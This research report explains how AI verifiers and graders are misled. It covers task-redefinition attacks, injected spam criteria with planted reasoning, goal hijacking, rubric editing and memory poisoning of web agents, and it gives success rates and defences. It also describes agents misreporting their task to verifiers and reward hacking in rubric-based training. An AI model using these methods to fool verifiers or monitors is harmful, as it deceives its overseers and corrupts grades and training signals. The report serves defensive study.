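# Task-redefinition attacks on AI verifiers and the defence of task grounding

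## What a verifier is asked to decide, and how that can be changed

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether submitted work meets a task. Developers use verifiers to grade answers, moderate posts, review code and score AI agents (language models that use tools to pursue a goal). A task-redefinition attack makes a verifier apply a different task from the one its operator set. The verifier may then run every check correctly and still judge the work against the wrong task. Task grounding is any defence that makes the verifier's decision depend on the original task rather than on the description of the task that arrives with the work.

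Neither "task-redefinition attack" nor "task grounding" is an established term. Researchers have studied the problem under several other names, mostly as a form of prompt injection, in which someone tries to steer a model against the intent of the people it works for by placing text in material the model reads.

### What goes in and what comes out

A verifier works from a task statement, a candidate and some evidence. The task statement is the trusted text or record where the verifier's principal (the person or organisation it works for) sets the goal, the criteria for success and the material they apply to. The candidate is the work being judged, plus any explanation its author attaches. Evidence is whatever the verifier can inspect to find out what the work actually does, such as files, logs or test results.

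The evidence a verifier receives depends on the setting. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks. In one of its benchmarks, which includes airline bookings, the verifier reads the agent's messages and the database before and after the attempt. In another, built from software repairs, it gets the patched code and runs its own tests on it. When the messages and the database both bear on a requirement, the verifier relies on the database, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. The verifier returns a pass, a fail or no verdict.

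Other verifiers return more than a verdict. The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) produces a certificate that lists the candidate's claims, the checks each claim requires, the evidence from those checks, and a verdict on the delivered result. A claim-level verdict is a decision on one statement within the candidate, separate from the decision on the whole candidate.

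For verifiers that are language models, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a general formula:

R = P(X, C)

Here X is the set of samples to evaluate, C is the evaluation context, P is the model's evaluation function and R is the result. The context can include instructions, criteria, worked examples and earlier conversation. The result is a score or assessment for one sample, a preference for two, and a ranking for more.

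The same arrangement appears in very different uses. In the question-answering setup of *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (2025), a model receives a question, the correct answer and a submitted answer, and outputs 1 or 0. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a moderation model that takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a classification with its reasoning. Older moderation classifiers learn from labelled examples and do not receive the policy as input. Supplying the policy as text lets a developer change the task in minutes, but the model then receives the task in the same form as the content.

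Verifiers usually score open-ended work against a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied rubrics for 24 investment-banking tasks, each with between 67 and 128 criteria that a verifier marks as met or unmet. Such grades are used as both benchmark results and training signals. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a training method in which a language model judges each criterion, and the weighted judgements are combined into the reward for the model being trained. A verifier's error then affects more than the grade for one piece of work, because training pushes the model towards whatever the verifier accepts.

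### Why a model can confuse the task with the material

In the formula above, the context and the samples are separate arguments, but a language model does not receive them separately. Software joins the instructions, the criteria and the candidate into one prompt, which the model processes as a single sequence of tokens (fragments of text).

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker enters data that the database runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate whatever the input. David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation to enforce, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. On this view, developers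 can reduce prompt injection but may never eliminate it.

Working verifiers put the task and the material to be judged in the same prompt. The judge in Gandalf, the verifier that Dücker and colleagues released, has a prompt containing the task instruction, the agent's final message and the criteria. *Mid-Harness* (2026) includes a prompt for a verifier that chooses an agent's next command. It combines the verifier's instructions with the original task, the commands so far, the state of the terminal and the candidate commands. The prompt labels the original task "the ground truth" and warns the model against "any drifted summary". This is a sensible precaution, and it shows that the designers expected competing versions of the task to appear. But the warning is also just text in the prompt, so it may influence the model but cannot guarantee that the model will follow it.

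Developers also wrap parts of a prompt in tags that mark where each part came from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of those tags. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal states, using identical passages inside different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style did not match its tag. The internal states mostly followed the style, so text that resembled a user's request registered as one even inside tags that marked it as tool output.

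Those experiments tested chat models and agents, so applying their results to verifiers requires an inference. It is a fairly small one, because an author's closing report often restates the job, and that restatement looks very much like a task statement. The verifier cannot discard the report, because it may need information in it, such as which files changed and how to run the program.

A conventional test program does not read the report, so no wording in the report can change what the program checks. But the program can be exploited in other ways. *Veritas* (Zhang et al.) describes an exploit that scored 100% on three agent benchmarks without solving any task, because the official verifiers ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its patch could modify.

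### A patch, a report and 12 tests

A constructed example shows how task redefinition differs from two similar attacks. A web application stores private records. Anyone, with or without an account, can read them through the record page or a download link. The verifier must decide whether a patch stops logged-out users from reading private records.

The patch adds a login check to the record page but leaves the download link alone. In the attached report, the author writes that the job was to make the 12 supplied tests pass, and that all 12 now pass. The tests cover only the record page. The verifier runs them, sees that they pass, and approves the patch, even though logged-out users can still download every record.

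Suppose the author had instead written that logged-out users can no longer reach any record. That would be a false claim about the work, but it would still address the right question. The verifier could show that it is false by gathering better evidence, in this case by requesting the download link without logging in.

Or suppose the author had hidden a note in the code telling any automated reviewer to approve the patch. David C gives the parallel case of a job applicant who hides text in a CV instructing the screening model to approve it for interview. Both are commands to return a given verdict. They give no reason to think the patch or CV is good, and they would work equally well in any other. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* uses "blind attack" for a wider group of cases in which the grader's decision does not depend on the correct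 answer. Overwriting the grader's instructions is one way to cause this.

The report about the 12 tests does neither. Its statements about the patch are true, and it contains no order to approve. Its one false statement is about the task. Rerunning the tests, however carefully, only confirms the report, because the evidence does support a pass on the question its author substituted. The verifier can find the error only by going back to the task statement. Sun and colleagues anticipate this substitution when they warn that a candidate might narrow its goal to passing the provided tests.

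Real attacks can mix these elements, for example by changing the task and also lying about the test results. The distinction still matters for measurement, because a defence that catches hidden commands may fail to catch a changed task, and a study of one kind of attack is weak evidence about the other.

An agent can mislead a verifier about its task without intending to. If it has worked for hours from a shortened summary of its instructions, it may misreport what it was asked to do, and the verifier then makes the same mistake as it would if the agent were deceiving it. The word "attack" applies only when someone is trying to cause that mistake.

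If the application's owner had told the verifier to run the 12 tests and decide on nothing else, there would be no task redefinition, and a pass would be the correct verdict on a badly chosen task. Such tasks occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues report in *Veritas* that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and discarded 68.3% of them. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder, and a year later 26 of those 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches. A candidate could benefit from those tests without changing the task.

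The task can also change legitimately. The owner might have decided halfway through to fix the record page now and the download link next week, and an author who reported that decision would be giving the verifier true and relevant information. The same sentence can therefore be an attack or a useful update, depending on whether someone with the authority to narrow the task had done so. Authority here means a source's right to make a particular decision, which comes from the principal or from the source's role. Writing the patch does not by itself give its author that right.

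### Changing the goal, the criterion or the scope

A task has a goal, criteria and material that the criteria apply to, and an attacker can change any of these. The same 12 tests can be the goal, the criteria or the material, depending on small differences in wording.

| Part of the task | How the author describes the job | What the verifier then decides |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To make the 12 tests pass | Whether the tests pass |
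| Criterion | To protect the records, which count as protected once the 12 tests pass | Whether the protection meets the author's standard |
| Scope | To protect the records on the page that the 12 tests cover | Whether logged-out users can read records on that page |

A changed goal gives the work a different purpose, so the verifier is no longer asked whether it protects the records. A verifier that compared the original and changed descriptions of the job would have a good chance of noticing.

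A changed criterion is harder to spot. The author still describes the job as protecting the records, as the task statement does, but changes the standard of proof. Task statements rarely spell out every standard, and a verifier often has to supply some of its own, so an author can offer one. Some of these offers are reasonable. Passing the tests is decent evidence that the records are protected, but it is a mistake to treat it as sufficient.

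Changing the scope can leave both the goal and the standard intact. The verifier may test the record page rigorously, try to read records while logged out, and correctly find that it cannot, but never check the download link. This attack can work even against a verifier that ignores the supplied tests and writes better ones, if it looks only where the author has pointed.

The three versions are not always easy to tell apart. A short report that "the 12 tests pass, so the work is complete" could imply any of them. Identifying which part has changed is still useful, because a defence that only compares the stated goal with the original would catch the first version in the table but could miss the other two.

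### Other names for related attacks

The oldest of the related names is goal hijacking. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, used the name for one of two attacks they studied on GPT-3. The other was prompt leaking, which extracts the model's hidden instructions. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes goal hijacking as redirecting a model from its original objective to one the attacker wants, such as printing a chosen phrase. It is thus prompt injection that replaces the model's whole goal. A hijacked verifier may stop verifying, whereas a verifier with a redefined task usually continues to verify, and may do so carefully. The two attacks overlap when the injected goal is also a verification task.

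*Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) introduced the term in its title for attacks that leave the goal unchanged. It sets three conditions: the explicit task instruction stays the same, no injected text directly commands a label or a change of task, and the model's final label differs from the one it gives without the attack. The paper's own method, the Criteria Attack, inserts invented decision rules, so this report classes it as a change of criterion. The three conditions are broader, though, because a persuasive lie about the work being checked could meet them all without changing any criterion.

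*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines task tampering by its effect on an agent, which is a harmful deviation in a decision that belongs to the task already in progress. The term is not quite a synonym for task redefinition, because it also covers false claims that leave the criterion unchanged. In one case, an agent must settle a refund using the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence claiming $1,074.99. The buyer can change the criterion by citing a non-existent policy that adds repair costs, or can falsely state that the authorised total is $1,074.99. Both count as task tampering, and the benchmark sorts such attacks by which of six parts of the agent's decision they target.

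The same work classifies content as an injection when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to settle. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a false reason would be misinformation rather than an injection, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer. Similarly, the patch's author is a natural source for what the patch changes, and can mislead the verifier about that, but has no authority over what the verifier must decide.

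Rubric manipulation differs from all of these in that the attacker edits the rubric. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, assume that the attacker cannot change the candidates or the model. Their method searches for rewordings that preserve the judge's accuracy on a benchmark while reducing it on a different set of cases, where it cut accuracy by up to 9.5% for helpfulness judgements and 27.9% for harmlessness judgements. Al Masoud and colleagues accordingly classify rubric manipulation separately from prompt injection, but they list it under training-time attacks, which fits awkwardly because the method never changes the judge's parameters.

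In this report, rubric manipulation means changing the criterion inside the task statement. A verifier that returns to its original instructions would then be following the attacker's version, so task grounding offers no protection against this attack unless someone also controls who can edit those instructions.

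## Why correct verdicts on every claim can still give the wrong result

A verdict is correct only relative to a task. Write q for the task that the principal set and y for the candidate, following the notation of Sun and colleagues. V(q, y) is the verdict of a verifier that applies q to y. If something leads the verifier to apply a different task, q′, it returns V(q′, y) instead. Suppose for now that the verifier makes no mistakes, so that it accepts exactly the work that meets whichever task it applies. A task-redefinition attack then succeeds when:

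V(q′, y) = accept, while V(q, y) = reject

Both verdicts are correct because they answer different questions. In the patch example, q is whether logged-out users can still read private records, and q′ is whether 12 tests pass.

Changing the task from q to q′ helps an attacker only if the candidate meets q′ but fails q. Such a q′ is often easy to find, because the attacker knows what the work does and can describe the job to match. If q′ is stricter than q, the verifier may reject good work, but it lets no bad work through.

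The change from q to q′ affects which claims the verifier checks, so checking those claims more carefully does not reveal it. A verifier usually breaks its task into requirements and accepts the work if it meets them all. The requirement that the download link must not work for logged-out users follows from q but not from q′, so a verifier that applies q′ never checks it. Someone auditing its log would see only correct verdicts.

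Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, describe the same problem in AI-produced research. An AI system translates a researcher's stated result into something a tool can run, such as a statistical script, and the tool returns a verdict. A good tool makes the step from script to verdict reliable, but it cannot show that the script matches the researcher's words. If the script uses a different subset of the data, the verdict is "still correct, but about something else". Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, give an example from puzzle games. Their system learned the rules by playing, then proved a minimum cost of winning. A proof checker accepted the proofs from all six runs, but two of the minimums were wrong for the real game because the system had learned some rules incorrectly.

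Adding verifiers does not help if they all take the task from the same source. As Eigner and colleagues point out, two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree. Suppose three verifiers each independently make a mistake 5% of the time. A majority vote is then wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But if all three have adopted q′ from the author's report, the vote only gives a more reliable answer to q′.

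### Two sources of wrong acceptance

Real verifiers make mistakes as well, so a wrong acceptance can come from an error on a claim or from a changed task. Consider only candidates that fail q, and define three rates:

- s is the share of these candidates for which the verifier applies a changed task that the candidate does meet.
- e is the rate at which the verifier accepts work that fails the task it is applying.
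- d is the rate at which it rejects work that meets the task it is applying.

The rate of wrong acceptance is then:

(1 − s)e + s(1 − d)

The first term covers errors on claims, and the second covers acceptances that are correct for q′ but wrong for q. The table applies the formula to 1,000 candidates that all fail q. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Verifier | Accepted through errors on claims | Accepted through a changed task | Total wrongly accepted |
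|---|---|---|---|
| e and d are 5%, s is 8% | 46 | 76 | 122 |
| Perfect claim checks, s is 8% | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| e and d are 5%, no changed tasks | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Perfect claim checking removes the first term and slightly increases the second. The fallible verifier mistakenly rejected four of the 80 candidates, which happened to be the right result for q. The perfect verifier accepts all 80.

With perfect checks, the rate of wrong acceptance is s, which depends on how authors behave. It might be low if they only occasionally misdescribe their task by accident. But an attacker can misdescribe it every time, so a low value measured on ordinary work is little evidence of how the verifier will perform under attack. It is also hard to measure s from verdicts alone, because an acceptance looks the same whichever task the verifier applied.

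*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separated two similar sources of error in real data, without an attacker. The researchers first compared the verifier used in training with a panel of three stronger models applying the same rubric, so disagreements pointed to mistakes in applying it. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that a weak verifier had newly credited near the start of training, and 65% by the end. With a strong verifier, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

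They then asked the panel to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise, and the rubric gave little weight to those faults.

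The rubric was the verifier's task in this experiment, and nobody had changed it, but it did not fully capture the quality it was supposed to measure. The result still supports the reasoning behind the formula, because a verifier that applied its criteria well could not make up for what the criteria left out. However, the two sources of error were not completely independent, since training with the strong verifier also roughly halved the decline in overall quality. The judges without a rubric were language models too, so their preferences are not a perfect measure of quality.

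### When a verifier fails to combine its checks

The formula represents claim checking as a single step, but a verifier must also combine its findings into a decision and report that decision. Either of these further steps can go wrong even when the task has not been redefined.

*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) studied how models combine checks when deciding whether evidence supports a scientific claim. A strict verifier accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, while a verifier using a shortcut checks only the most prominent part and accepts the claim if that part holds. Existing benchmarks cannot distinguish the two, because their false claims usually get the most prominent part wrong, for example by changing a number or reversing a trend.

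The researchers therefore built false claims whose most prominent part was true. They started with a true claim and had a model map out the reasoning behind it, from facts stated directly in the source to conclusions that combined several facts. They then corrupted one of the conclusions and left the facts unchanged. For example, a claim might report a clinical trial's numbers correctly but apply them to a wider group of patients than the trial covered. One of the researchers checked the claims by hand and kept 583 of 685, drawn from clinical-trial reports, scientific tables and charts.

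They tested eight commercial models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4. On all three kinds of source, every model rejected these claims less often than ordinary false claims, by 2.0 to 26.7 percentage points. The largest gap was for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts, where it wrongly accepted 12.7% of the ordinary false claims and 39.4% of the new ones. GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted 7.5% of the ordinary false claims on charts and 12.3% of the new ones.

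A further test suggested that the models could find the relevant facts but struggled to combine them. Giving them a list of the facts did not consistently help, but adding the intermediate conclusions did. With the full map of the reasoning, their accuracy came close to its maximum on trial reports and tables. Instructions were less useful. When the researchers told Gemini 3.0 Flash to list every part of a claim and check each one, it accepted fewer false claims but also rejected more true ones.

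These failures differ from task redefinition because the models kept to the right task. Each false claim contained a part that the evidence contradicted, so a verifier that judged every part correctly would have rejected it. In the formula, these acceptances count towards e, and better claim checking would prevent them.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) came closer to a case where every individual check is correct and the whole is still wrong. They took summaries of books and television episodes, shuffled the events, and had a model turn each shuffled list into a continuous story. The events were all true, but their order was false, and so were the causes the order implied. FactScore, a method that splits a text into single facts and checks them one at a time, performed at about chance in distinguishing these stories from accurate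 summaries, scoring 50.45 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best evaluator they tested, GPT-4o mini given the whole text, scored only 64.23.

Here the verifier's method checked whether each event happened instead of whether the story was true. This resembles a changed criterion, but the change was part of the verifier's design before any candidate arrived. A designer can therefore fix it by adding the missing check. Zheng and colleagues built an evaluator that also checks the order of events, and it did better than the existing fact-by-fact methods. There may be no general fix, though. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered guaranteeing that splitting a claim into smaller ones preserves its truth.

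### When the verdict is right but the report is wrong

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) studied systems in which a language model passes a logic question to a solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a formula. The solver returns a verdict with a certificate that another program can check. The language model then explains the result to the user, a step Huang and Deng call narration. The certificate covers the verdict but not the explanation.

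In the experiments, each formula described a possible counterexample to some property, so the property held if the solver found the formula unsatisfiable and failed if the solver found it satisfiable. A fixed rule, ρ, turned each verdict v into the correct conclusion, ρ(v). The attacker could not affect the verdict but tried to make the model state the opposite of ρ(v).

The researchers tested five open-weight models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters. The formulas had only 8 or 10 variables, so the researchers could confirm every verdict independently. They placed the attack text either inside the formula or in a note beside the verdict. Each model received 24 formulas with each of four attack texts, for 480 runs across all models. The models stated the wrong conclusion in 295 runs (61%). In 57% of those failures, the model quoted the solver's verdict correctly but drew the opposite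 conclusion. A monitor that compared only the quoted verdict with the real one would have missed these cases.

A stronger system prompt told the model that the formula and notes were untrusted and that the solver's verdict was authoritative. This reduced the failures to 68 of 480, or 14%. The researchers' more reliable solution was to have ordinary software, rather than the model, compute the conclusion ρ(v) and show it to the user, whatever the model writes. They proved that this brings the rate of reversed conclusions to zero, as long as the formula correctly represents the user's question.

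Task redefinition would affect that condition. In the narration gap, the system reaches the right verdict on the right question and then misreports it, whereas in task redefinition the verdict already answers the wrong question, so even software that reported it faithfully would give the user V(q′, y).

### Treating the task as one more claim

A verifier could perhaps check the author's claim about the task too, but only with evidence of what the principal asked for. The code and test results show what the patch does, but not what the owner wanted it to do. If the only description of the task comes from the author, the verifier can only compare that description with itself, and it will match.

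A verifier with an independent record of the task can compare q′ with q and notice the difference. But it could also apply q directly and ignore the author's version. Sun and colleagues do something similar by hiding the candidate from the component that writes the acceptance criteria. The comparison is still useful for detecting that someone has misdescribed the task.

A record can look official without being independent. Ye and colleagues found that both a text's style and a plain statement of where it came from can mislead models about its source. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, they measured how strongly models mistook the injected text for text from a trusted source. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was weakest and 70% where it was strongest. A convincing imitation of a task statement might mislead a verifier in the same way.

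Where the record is stored matters too. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) attacked Agent-E and Browser-use, two web agents running on GPT-4o. They changed only the agent's stored plan or memory, not the user's request, the web pages or the system prompt. On 45 browsing tasks, they tried to make the agents send the user's private details to an outside site. Their strongest attack succeeded in 46% of attempts on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use, even with defences against prompt injection in place. By the same reasoning, a stored task summary that the candidate's author can edit is a poor reference for a verifier.

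Agent-E still had the user's original request when it followed the altered plan. It resisted inserted steps unrelated to the request, but often accepted steps that looked like a natural continuation of it. So the comparison requires an independent record, but having one does not guarantee that the model will compare well.

The record must also include any later changes to the task. If an author says that the owner has since narrowed the job, the verifier cannot refute this by rereading the original task statement, because the two are consistent. Huang and Deng tested a similar attack against their stronger system prompt. They added a note saying that the prompt's warning about untrusted text no longer applied, and the models then stated the wrong conclusion in 43% of 120 runs, compared with 14% under the original attacks. The models had the real instructions but no separate record of whether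 anyone had changed them.

Even a complete and current record may not set a standard of proof, in which case the author's claim that 12 passing tests are enough does not contradict it. Eigner and colleagues argue that when a statement has more than one reading, the person responsible for it has to choose between them. A verifier that cannot ask that person must either withhold its verdict or choose a standard itself.

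## Replacing the criteria while the named task stays the same

When a task statement doesn't specify the standard for judging a candidate, the candidate's author can supply one. For example, a spam filter built on a language model has to decide whether an email, the candidate, is spam. The filter's instructions may name this task without defining spam, because most people know roughly what the word means, and the sender of a fraudulent email wants it to get through.

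Liu and colleagues, in *Reasoning Hijacking*, exploited that gap. Their Criteria Attack adds the sender's own definition of spam to the end of an email. The filter still sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail, as its operator asked, but it applies the sender's definition. In one of their examples, the added text limits spam to emails with active links, so the filter passes a fraudulent email that has no links.

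### Why the attack uses criteria that the email fails

Language models often list criteria before giving a label, even when nobody asks them to, and the list then influences the label. Planted criteria look like part of such a list, so a model may continue from them as if it had written them.

Only some criteria help the sender. Suppose spam often contains links, offers prizes or asks for money, and the email is a fake invoice that asks for money but has no link or prize. A rule that spam must ask for money would still classify the email as spam, but a rule that spam must contain a link would wrongly clear it, and the model can confirm for itself that the email has no link.

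Liu and colleagues automated the choice. An attacking model lists reasons why labelled examples deserve their labels, and clustering reduces these to a short set of typical criteria. The attacking model then looks for criteria that usually go with the email's true label but that this email does not meet. In symbols, the attack draws on the set

M(x) = {c ∈ C : g(x, c) = 0}

where x is the email, C is the set of typical criteria for its true label, and g(x, c) is 1 if the email meets criterion c and 0 if it does not. This set is rarely empty, because typical criteria are common signs and not requirements. Most spam may well contain a link, but it does not follow that an email without one is legitimate. The attack presents the common sign as a requirement. The filter then checks for a link, correctly finds none, and reaches the wrong verdict.

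The full attack also includes planted reasoning that checks the email against the criteria one by one, finds that it fails them, and concludes with the wrong label. This does more than change the criteria, because it also applies them for the model and supplies a verdict. The researchers' definition forbids the attack from commanding a label. A stated conclusion is not quite a command, but it could influence a model in much the same way. The version without the reasoning is therefore the fairest measure of what new criteria do on their own.

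### Results on three classification tasks

The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 emails, 1,000 Wikipedia comments to be classified as toxic or not, and 2,000 film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. Each set was split evenly between its two labels. Five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters took turns as attacker and victim. The attack success rate was the share of items that the victim judged correctly at first but wrongly once the attack text was added. It counts changes in both directions, so it includes legitimate emails newly marked as spam, which would not help a spammer.

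This table gives the success rates for two of the victims, with Qwen3-30B as the attacker and no defence in place.

| Text added | Victim | Toxic comments | Film reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unmet criteria, with reasoning | Qwen3-4B | 89.9% | 78.2% | 92.7% |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 93.7% | 93.9% | 96.1% |
| One unmet criterion, with reasoning | Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 91.9% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
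| Random typical criteria, with reasoning | Qwen3-4B | 68.5% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 70.7% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
| Unmet criteria, no reasoning | Qwen3-4B | 61.6% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 54.8% | 58.2% | 45.5% |

Adding unmet criteria without reasoning changed between 35% and 62% of correct verdicts, with an average of 55 tokens of added text. This is the best evidence here that a new criterion can mislead a model by itself. Adding the reasoning raised the rates to between 78% and 96%.

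Choosing unmet criteria mattered much more for reviews and comments than for spam, where random criteria did nearly as well. A second criterion added little. The researchers describe the loss from using only one as modest, but for reviews on Qwen3-4B, one criterion worked better than two, with 91% success compared with 78%.

They also tried three defences that change only the prompt, such as placing the data between instructions. These barely weakened the Criteria Attack. Its success on Gemma-3-27B stayed between 94% and 96% on every task under every defence. Attacks that try to replace the goal were less stable. With no defence, one that combines several older techniques succeeded on every review that Gemma-3-27B had judged correctly, but adding a defensive instruction to the prompt reduced its success to 1.6%. The exception was the Topic Attack, which gradually leads the model from the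 original subject to a new instruction. It succeeded every time on Qwen3-4B under all three defences, though it needed about twice as much text and did much worse against Gemma-3-27B on reviews.

The sender does not need to know what emails the filter usually receives. When the attacking model took its criteria from 1,000 invented emails, the attack on Gemma-3-27B succeeded on 97.9% of real emails, slightly more often than before. This is not very surprising, because the typical signs of spam are common knowledge.

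Victims that were more accurate on ordinary items also tended to be easier to attack, with a correlation of 0.62 across the 15 model-task pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest that some tasks are easy because a few surface signs usually give the right answer, and that a model relying on such signs will readily accept different ones. Fifteen data points cannot establish that explanation, but they are evidence against using accuracy on ordinary items to measure resistance to attack.

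Qwen3-30B was unusually hard to mislead about reviews, and gpt-oss-20B about toxic comments. But every victim model had at least one task on which at least one attacker succeeded more than 80% of the time.

### Checking that the filter still follows its instructions

The researchers added a small extra requirement, which they called a canary task, to the filter's trusted instructions. They then checked whether the victim, Gemma-3-27B, still met this requirement under attack, to find out whether it had abandoned its original task. They used four versions of the canary task.

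| Extra requirement | No attack | Criteria Attack | Six goal-hijacking attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add some text | 100% | 98% | 32–49% |
| Do a further task | 69% | 76% | 0–11% |
| Use different labels | 100% | 98% | 9–49% |
| Answer in JSON, a data format | 100% | 98% | 24–49% |

Under the Criteria Attack, the filter complied about as often as it did with no attack. Under the goal-hijacking attacks, it complied less than half the time. The further task was evidently difficult, since the filter often failed it even on clean emails.

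The researchers conclude that the model's intent stays aligned with its instructions. The test supports only the narrower claim that the model keeps following the parts of its instructions that the attack doesn't change. It can print the right labels in the right format while using them to mean something its operator would reject. This defeats any monitor that only checks whether the filter is still filtering spam. However, a score based on the model's attention to its instructions did separate attacked emails from clean ones.

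### Models trained to ignore injected instructions

A stronger kind of defence changes the model itself. StruQ puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate parts of a structured prompt, and trains the model to follow only the instructions. SecAlign trains the model, on inputs that contain an injection, to prefer a response that follows the original instruction over one that follows the injected one. Liu and colleagues tested all their attacks against both defences.

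| Task | Defence | Criteria Attack | Topic Attack | Best of five other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | StruQ | 47.3% | 12.3% | 18.1% |
| Film reviews | StruQ | 56.1% | 7.2% | 11.0% |
| Spam | StruQ | 58.9% | 39.6% | 37.9% |
| Toxic comments | SecAlign | 15.2% | 15.4% | 9.1% |
| Film reviews | SecAlign | 22.8% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Spam | SecAlign | 55.3% | 84.8% | 23.6% |

The researchers say that their attack can bypass both defences. The StruQ results support this, because the Criteria Attack beat every rival by a wide margin on all three tasks. The SecAlign results are mixed. The attack was clearly the strongest on reviews but still failed more than three times in four, and on toxic comments it did no better than the Topic Attack. On spam it succeeded more than half the time, but the Topic Attack did far better, so SecAlign's weakness there was not specific to changed criteria.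 The comparison does not include the same models without their defences, so readers cannot tell how much protection either defence added.

How developers train these models suggests why the models might accept injected criteria. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers trained Meta-SecAlign, a later model in the same line. They took an ordinary instruction with some data, inserted an instruction from an unrelated example into the data, and trained the model to follow the first instruction and ignore the second. Many of the injections in this training therefore set a different task. A definition of spam inside an email does not, so it may not resemble anything the model has learned to ignore.

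More recent tests support this explanation for a broader group of attacks. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared injections that abandon the user's task with ones that stay close to it. For a workshop announcement, the first kind might have the model print an unrelated word, while the second might have it give the wrong starting time. They tested seven models, six of them commercial, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on tasks from ten datasets. They counted an attack as successful on a task if at least one of three attempts worked and the same fault did not appear without an injection.

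For every model, injections aimed at an incorrect answer to the user's own question succeeded more often than unrelated injections, by 9 to 36 percentage points. For the seventh model, Meta-SecAlign-70B, the success rate was 3.2% for unrelated injections and 36.7% for those aimed at an incorrect answer. The rate was 18.4% for answers that were both related to the task and harmful.

These injections mostly tell the model what to answer rather than change the criterion. The two sets also differed in more than their relevance to the task, since many of the unrelated injections asked for advertisements or suspicious links, which models may refuse for other reasons. But the comparison does show that a low success rate on unrelated injections can hide a much higher one on injections that fit the task.

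*SecPO* itself proposes a training target that would cover changed criteria, at least in principle. Meta-SecAlign's training keeps the new model close to the original, undefended model's behaviour on injected inputs, which is exactly where that model is unsafe. Chen and colleagues instead compare the new model with an ideal one that satisfies

π_ideal(y | injected input) = π_original(y | clean input)

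Here π(y | input) is the probability that a model gives response y to an input. The ideal model responds to an input containing an injection exactly as the original model would respond to the same input without it. During training the developers insert the injections themselves, so they have the clean version of every input and can calculate the right-hand side.

A spam filter that met this condition would be immune to the Criteria Attack, because the attack succeeds only when it changes the label the filter gives to the clean email. Real training only approximates the condition, on the kinds of injection that the developers thought to include. Chen and colleagues trained against much stronger attacks than Meta-SecAlign's developers did, by searching during training for injections that worked on the model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, they tested an adaptive attacker, which designs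 its attacks with knowledge of the defence. With 800 attempts per task, it succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against their model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Those tests counted an attack as successful if the model carried out the injected instruction, so they did not measure how well the method resists a planted definition.

It would also be harder to apply to verifiers. Chen and colleagues assume that the model has been told which text it can trust and that it should follow no instructions in the rest, but a verifier may need some of the instructions in an author's report.

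### Editing the rubric itself

In all these attacks, the new criteria come with the candidate. Rubric manipulation instead puts them in the verifier's own rubric. Ding and colleagues call the result Rubric-Induced Preference Drift. Their judge compares two responses and picks the better one. Developers measure how often it agrees with human choices on a benchmark, then use it on other material, called the target, where they cannot check it as thoroughly.

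Let A(R, D) be the judge's rate of agreement with human choices on dataset D when it uses rubric R. Changing the rubric from R to R′ causes drift if both of these conditions hold:

A(R′, target) < A(R, target) − τ

A(R′, benchmark) ≥ A(R, benchmark) − ε

The margin τ sets how large the loss on the target must be, and the tolerance ε sets how much the benchmark score may fall.

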